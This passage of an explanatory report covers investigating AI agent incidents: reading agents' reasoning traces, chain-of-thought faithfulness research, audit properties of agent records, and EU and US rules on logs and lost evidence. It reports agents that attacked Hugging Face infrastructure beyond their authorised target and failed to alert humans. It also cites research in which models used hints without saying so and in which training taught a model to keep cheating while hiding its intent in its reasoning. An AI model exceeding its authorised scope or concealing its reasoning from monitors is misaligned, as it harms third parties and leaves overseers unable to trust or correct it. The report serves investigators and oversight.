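Investigators know about the agents' motives mostly from their written reasoning. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they didn't just submit these answers. It would be hard to explain why from their actions alone, but their reasoning shows that they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer in an unintended way. OpenAI used no such check, so much of what followed was driven by a false belief.

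The reasoning also shows that many agents recognised the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This is good evidence that the limit was part of the agent's processing, though it doesn't prove that the model understood the limit as a person would.

What a model leaves out is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator can't assume that a motive was absent just because the text doesn't mention it. For example, Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, which makes such a plan less likely but doesn't rule it out.

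Training can make the text even less reliable. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training for writing about its intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about its intention. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model's reasoning during training. OpenAI tries to avoid doing so, according to Wijk and colleagues.

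Where possible, an investigator should check an agent's written reasoning against records of what it did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did. That count depends on what the agents wrote down, but an investigator can use records of their actions to check that none of them alerted anyone.

### When there are no logs

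*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five properties that an agent system needs if people are to hold anyone responsible for its actions:

- Action recoverability: someone can reconstruct what the agent did.
- Lifecycle coverage: the evidence covers every stage of the system's life.
- Policy checkability: someone can compare the actions with the rules.
- Responsibility attribution: someone can trace an action to the person or component behind it.
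- Evidence integrity: nobody can change the evidence unnoticed.

By these standards, the Hugging Face records documented actions well, since the investigators could trace 93 of 100 messages to a specific step. The instructions were clear enough to check the agents' behaviour against. Coverage was much poorer because the outsiders saw almost nothing of the training or the earlier incidents. False entries also weakened the integrity of some transcripts.

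The paper also surveys six prominent open-source agent projects and reports 617 security findings. These findings suggest that many systems lack basic protections that reliable records depend on, but they don't measure how many actions went unlogged. Controlled experiments recovered some information about responsibility even without conventional logs. Such partial information can give an investigator a lead, but she would want other evidence before blaming anyone.

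### Records the law requires

The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that score people's creditworthiness, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

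These duties have been postponed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), from The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

If the bank refused our applicant on 14 March and kept its logs for only the six-month minimum, it could delete them in mid-September, perhaps a week before she complained. Financial law often requires banks to keep records longer. The Act also doesn't list the fields that a credit system must log, so it doesn't expressly require the bank to keep all 200 input values.

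Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate after a serious incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the Act largely leaves cars to vehicle-approval rules. It also exempts research and testing before a system's release, and that exemption would cover much of what OpenAI was doing in July.

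### What courts may infer from lost evidence

Courts have long drawn conclusions from a party's failure to produce evidence. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume the stones were of the finest quality.

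American federal courts now apply a narrower rule to electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. It applies when a party should have preserved information for a lawsuit it was facing or could foresee, failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace what was lost. If the applicant sued a bank under this rule, the outcome would depend on why her file was missing:

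- If the bank deleted the file on schedule, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule gives the court no power to penalise it.
- If she had threatened to sue and the bank carelessly let the deletion go ahead, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to her case, but no more than that requires.
- If the bank deleted the file in order to deprive her of it, the court may presume that the contents were unfavourable to the bank, tell the jury to do so, or even decide the case against it.

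The rule wouldn't apply if an expert recovered the file, as the plaintiffs' hacker did in the Tesla case. It also doesn't cover records the bank never made, so a company that expects trouble may be safer recording less.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive partly removes this incentive. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The same presumption applies if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of harm that occurred, and the directive's preamble gives missing logging equipment as an example. These rules could help an injured cyclist but not a refused loan applicant, because the directive covers only harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data.

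The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence. If it fails, the cyclist may win his case even though nobody learns what the car's cameras recorded. A crash investigator shouldn't rely on the presumption in her own report, which should list the cause for those seconds as unknown.
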